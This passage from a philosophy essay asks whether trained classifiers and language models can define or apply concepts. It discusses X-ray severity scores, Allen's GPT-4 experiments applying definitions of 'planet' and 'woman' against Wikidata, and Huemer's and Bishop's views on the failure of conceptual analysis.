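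*Conceptual engineering using large language models* (Allen, 2023) draws on a proposal by the philosopher Jennifer Nado. Nado thinks that people who redesign concepts should aim to produce classification procedures, meaning any procedures that sort things into those inside a category and those outside it. In her view, the task is to decide how we should classify things, not what our words should mean. A trained classifier easily qualifies as such a procedure, so the proposal seems to allow for learned systems.

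An obvious objection is that the network's rule does not use the concepts of any theory, so it lacks the connections that Carnap wanted exactness to provide. A zoologist can infer that an animal has gills from knowing that it falls under "piscis". The network's rule is a long calculation on pixel brightness, so a doctor who knows only that a knee scored 0.7 can infer nothing else about the knee until somebody has studied what such scores correlate with, and nobody can explain why the network disagrees with the experts when it does.

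This objection is only partly right, because people can have good reason to adopt a boundary as a whole without having a separate reason for each case. Doctors could adopt a network's boundary because they expect it to be fruitful, just as zoologists adopted theirs. Similarly, physicists had good reason to use Regnault's air thermometer before anyone had an adequate theory of its readings.

A more serious problem is that a network that defines a concept can never be wrong about it. Suppose someone alters a few dots in an X-ray, too faintly for anyone to see, and the network's score falls from 0.8 to 0.3. By the network's definition, the patient's osteoarthritis is no longer severe, although nothing in her knee has changed. Doctors would surely say the network had made an error, but they would then be relying on another concept of severity, one that the network only measures. A written rule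 is distinct from any particular application of it, so people can show that someone has applied it wrongly.

It seems better to treat a learned system as an instrument, somewhat like a thermoscope, than as the definition of a concept. Until 2019, physicists defined the kilogram as the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris, but they already had a theory of mass, and the cylinder determined only the size of the unit. A network would have to determine the whole concept. If researchers find out which feature of the knee explains both the scores and the pain, they can describe that feature in medical terms and have an explicatum.

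### A language model that applies a written definition

People can also write the definition themselves and have a learned system apply it. In *Carnap's Robot Redux*, Allen traces this idea to a 1955 essay in which Carnap imagined giving a robot a definition and a description of something, then asking whether the thing falls under the definition. Allen's 2023 experiments used GPT-4, a language model, in place of the robot.

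Allen used three definitions of "planet", one from a dictionary and two from the International Astronomical Union's 2006 meeting. He also used three definitions of "woman", one from a dictionary, one from a vocabulary of LGBTQ+ terms, and one by the philosopher Sally Haslanger. Haslanger defines a woman roughly as someone whom society marks for a subordinate position because of bodily features associated with the female role in reproduction, and who is subordinate partly for that reason. For each concept, Allen took 50 examples and 50 non-examples from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit. He gave the model a short Wikipedia description of each one and required it to write out its reasons before answering.

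GPT-4 disagreed with Wikidata on only 18 of the 600 answers. After reading GPT-4's reasons, Allen blamed Wikidata for 12 of these disagreements. For example, Wikidata listed one object as a planet although its description called it a brown dwarf, which is too massive to be a planet but not massive enough to shine like a star. Most of the disagreements about planets concerned bodies beyond Neptune, which had made astronomers want a new definition of "planet".

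The 12 are less impressive than they seem. Allen counted a case once for each definition, so the brown dwarf accounts for three of the 18 disagreements and two people account for another five. He was also the only judge. He reviewed only the disagreements, and this can make a system look better than it is, as in the example of the scans.

The high agreement is a reason to doubt that GPT-4 followed the definitions. The astronomers' final definition requires a planet to orbit the Sun. Only eight known bodies meet that definition, so at least 42 of the 50 "planets" from Wikidata should have failed it. Yet GPT-4 disagreed with Wikidata about planets only nine times across all three definitions, so it must usually have ignored the words "the Sun". Most astronomers would probably approve, since they also call bodies around other stars planets, but the definition excludes those bodies.

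Haslanger's definition raises the same doubt. By that definition, someone who escapes subordination is not a woman, and you can seldom tell from a short biography whether its subject is subordinated. Close agreement with Wikidata therefore suggests that the model relied mostly on the everyday concept.

GPT-4 found too little evidence that Waltraud Klasnic, a former governor of the Austrian state of Styria, was a woman in Haslanger's sense. Allen calls this an error because the model misread one of the conditions and ignored signs in the text such as the word "née". The model's reasoning was confused, since it treated her high office as a sign that society had marked her for a subordinate position. But "née" is evidence only that she is a woman in the everyday sense, so the verdict may still be defensible.

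When a language model fills gaps in a definition with what it has learned from other text, its answers may be sensible, but nobody knows how much of them came from the definition. Testers could find out by giving an invented word a definition that departs sharply from ordinary usage, such as the botanist's definition of a berry. A model that followed the definition would accept bananas and reject strawberries. GPT-4 is several generations old, so current models might do better on such a test, but a high score against a database of ordinary usage would not show that they do.

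Readers can at least compare the model's written reasons with the definition, although Allen acknowledges that some of those reasons contained false claims. He proposes using the database to decide how far to trust the model, and the model to find mistakes in the database. This resembles Chang's repeated correction. But if the database and the text the model learned from contain the same mistake, comparing the model with the database will not reveal it.

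### Concepts that resist definition

All of this assumes that somebody can write a good definition. Huemer (2015), in *The Failure of Analysis and the Nature of Concepts*, argues that twentieth-century philosophers should have been able to define concepts such as knowledge if anyone could. They understood the concepts as well as anyone, had plenty of time and worked in a supportive community. Yet they refuted many definitions and established hardly any.

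The best-known failure is the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Someone who glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time has a true belief and a good reason for it, but most philosophers would deny that she knows the time.

Huemer's argument can support learned systems. People apply the word "know" confidently without a definition, and they seem to have learned it mainly from examples. A program trained on examples might also learn the word's boundary without anybody having to state it. *The Possibility of Conceptual Clarity in Philosophy* (Bishop, 1992) gives a reason to think that philosophers' failure to find definitions was not merely due to lack of effort. A traditional definition lists conditions that everything under the concept must meet. The more things fall under a concept, the fewer conditions they all have in common, and the less likely those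 conditions are to exclude everything else. A neural network does not have to use such a list.

But philosophers give up a definition after one convincing counterexample, while developers may be happy with a classifier that matches 98% of the labels. If 1,000 everyday cases included two like the stopped clock, the definition of knowledge as justified true belief could match people's judgements on 99.8% of them. The failure of exact definitions therefore does not show that learned systems follow ordinary concepts more closely than simple rules do. In a doctoral thesis, Frisby also rejects Huemer's premise and argues that analysis has not failed.

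Defenders of explication can accept the premise, because the record Huemer describes counts against definitions that have to match existing usage everywhere, which Carnap never required. Bishop takes much the same position, although he calls it conceptual revision and uses "explication" for definitions that preserve every clear case. He recommends adopting the concept from the best available empirical theory, as long as it is reasonably similar to the old one. Chemists, for example, define gold as the element with atomic number 79. If that element were a purple liquid in some imaginary world, many people would refuse to call it gold, but this would not give chemists a reason to change their definition.

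This is convincing for gold, because chemistry provides a successful theory, but less convincing for a good essay or a wrong action, because we have no comparable theory of what should replace the old concept. Bishop quotes J. J. C. Smart, who defended utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. Smart said that conflict with some of our moral judgements need not be decisive, because he was concerned with what our moral customs ought to be. He was right that a revision can overrule intuitions, but he had nothing like a chemist's successful predictions to show that his revision was an improvement.

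Someone who relies on a learned approximation cannot say why a case falls on one side of the boundary, or change part of the boundary while leaving the rest alone. If she uses an explicit rule instead, she may lose knowledge that experts can use but cannot describe, and her new concept may no longer apply to the question people asked.

Developers can sometimes combine the two approaches. They could train a system to measure features, such as the width of the space in a knee joint, while specialists write the rule that turns the measurements into a diagnosis. A doctor who disagreed with the diagnosis could check whether she objected to a measurement or to the rule. But if the specialists who labelled the training scans all misjudged the width in the same way, their error would still affect the diagnosis, and it might be harder to notice because the rule looked sound.
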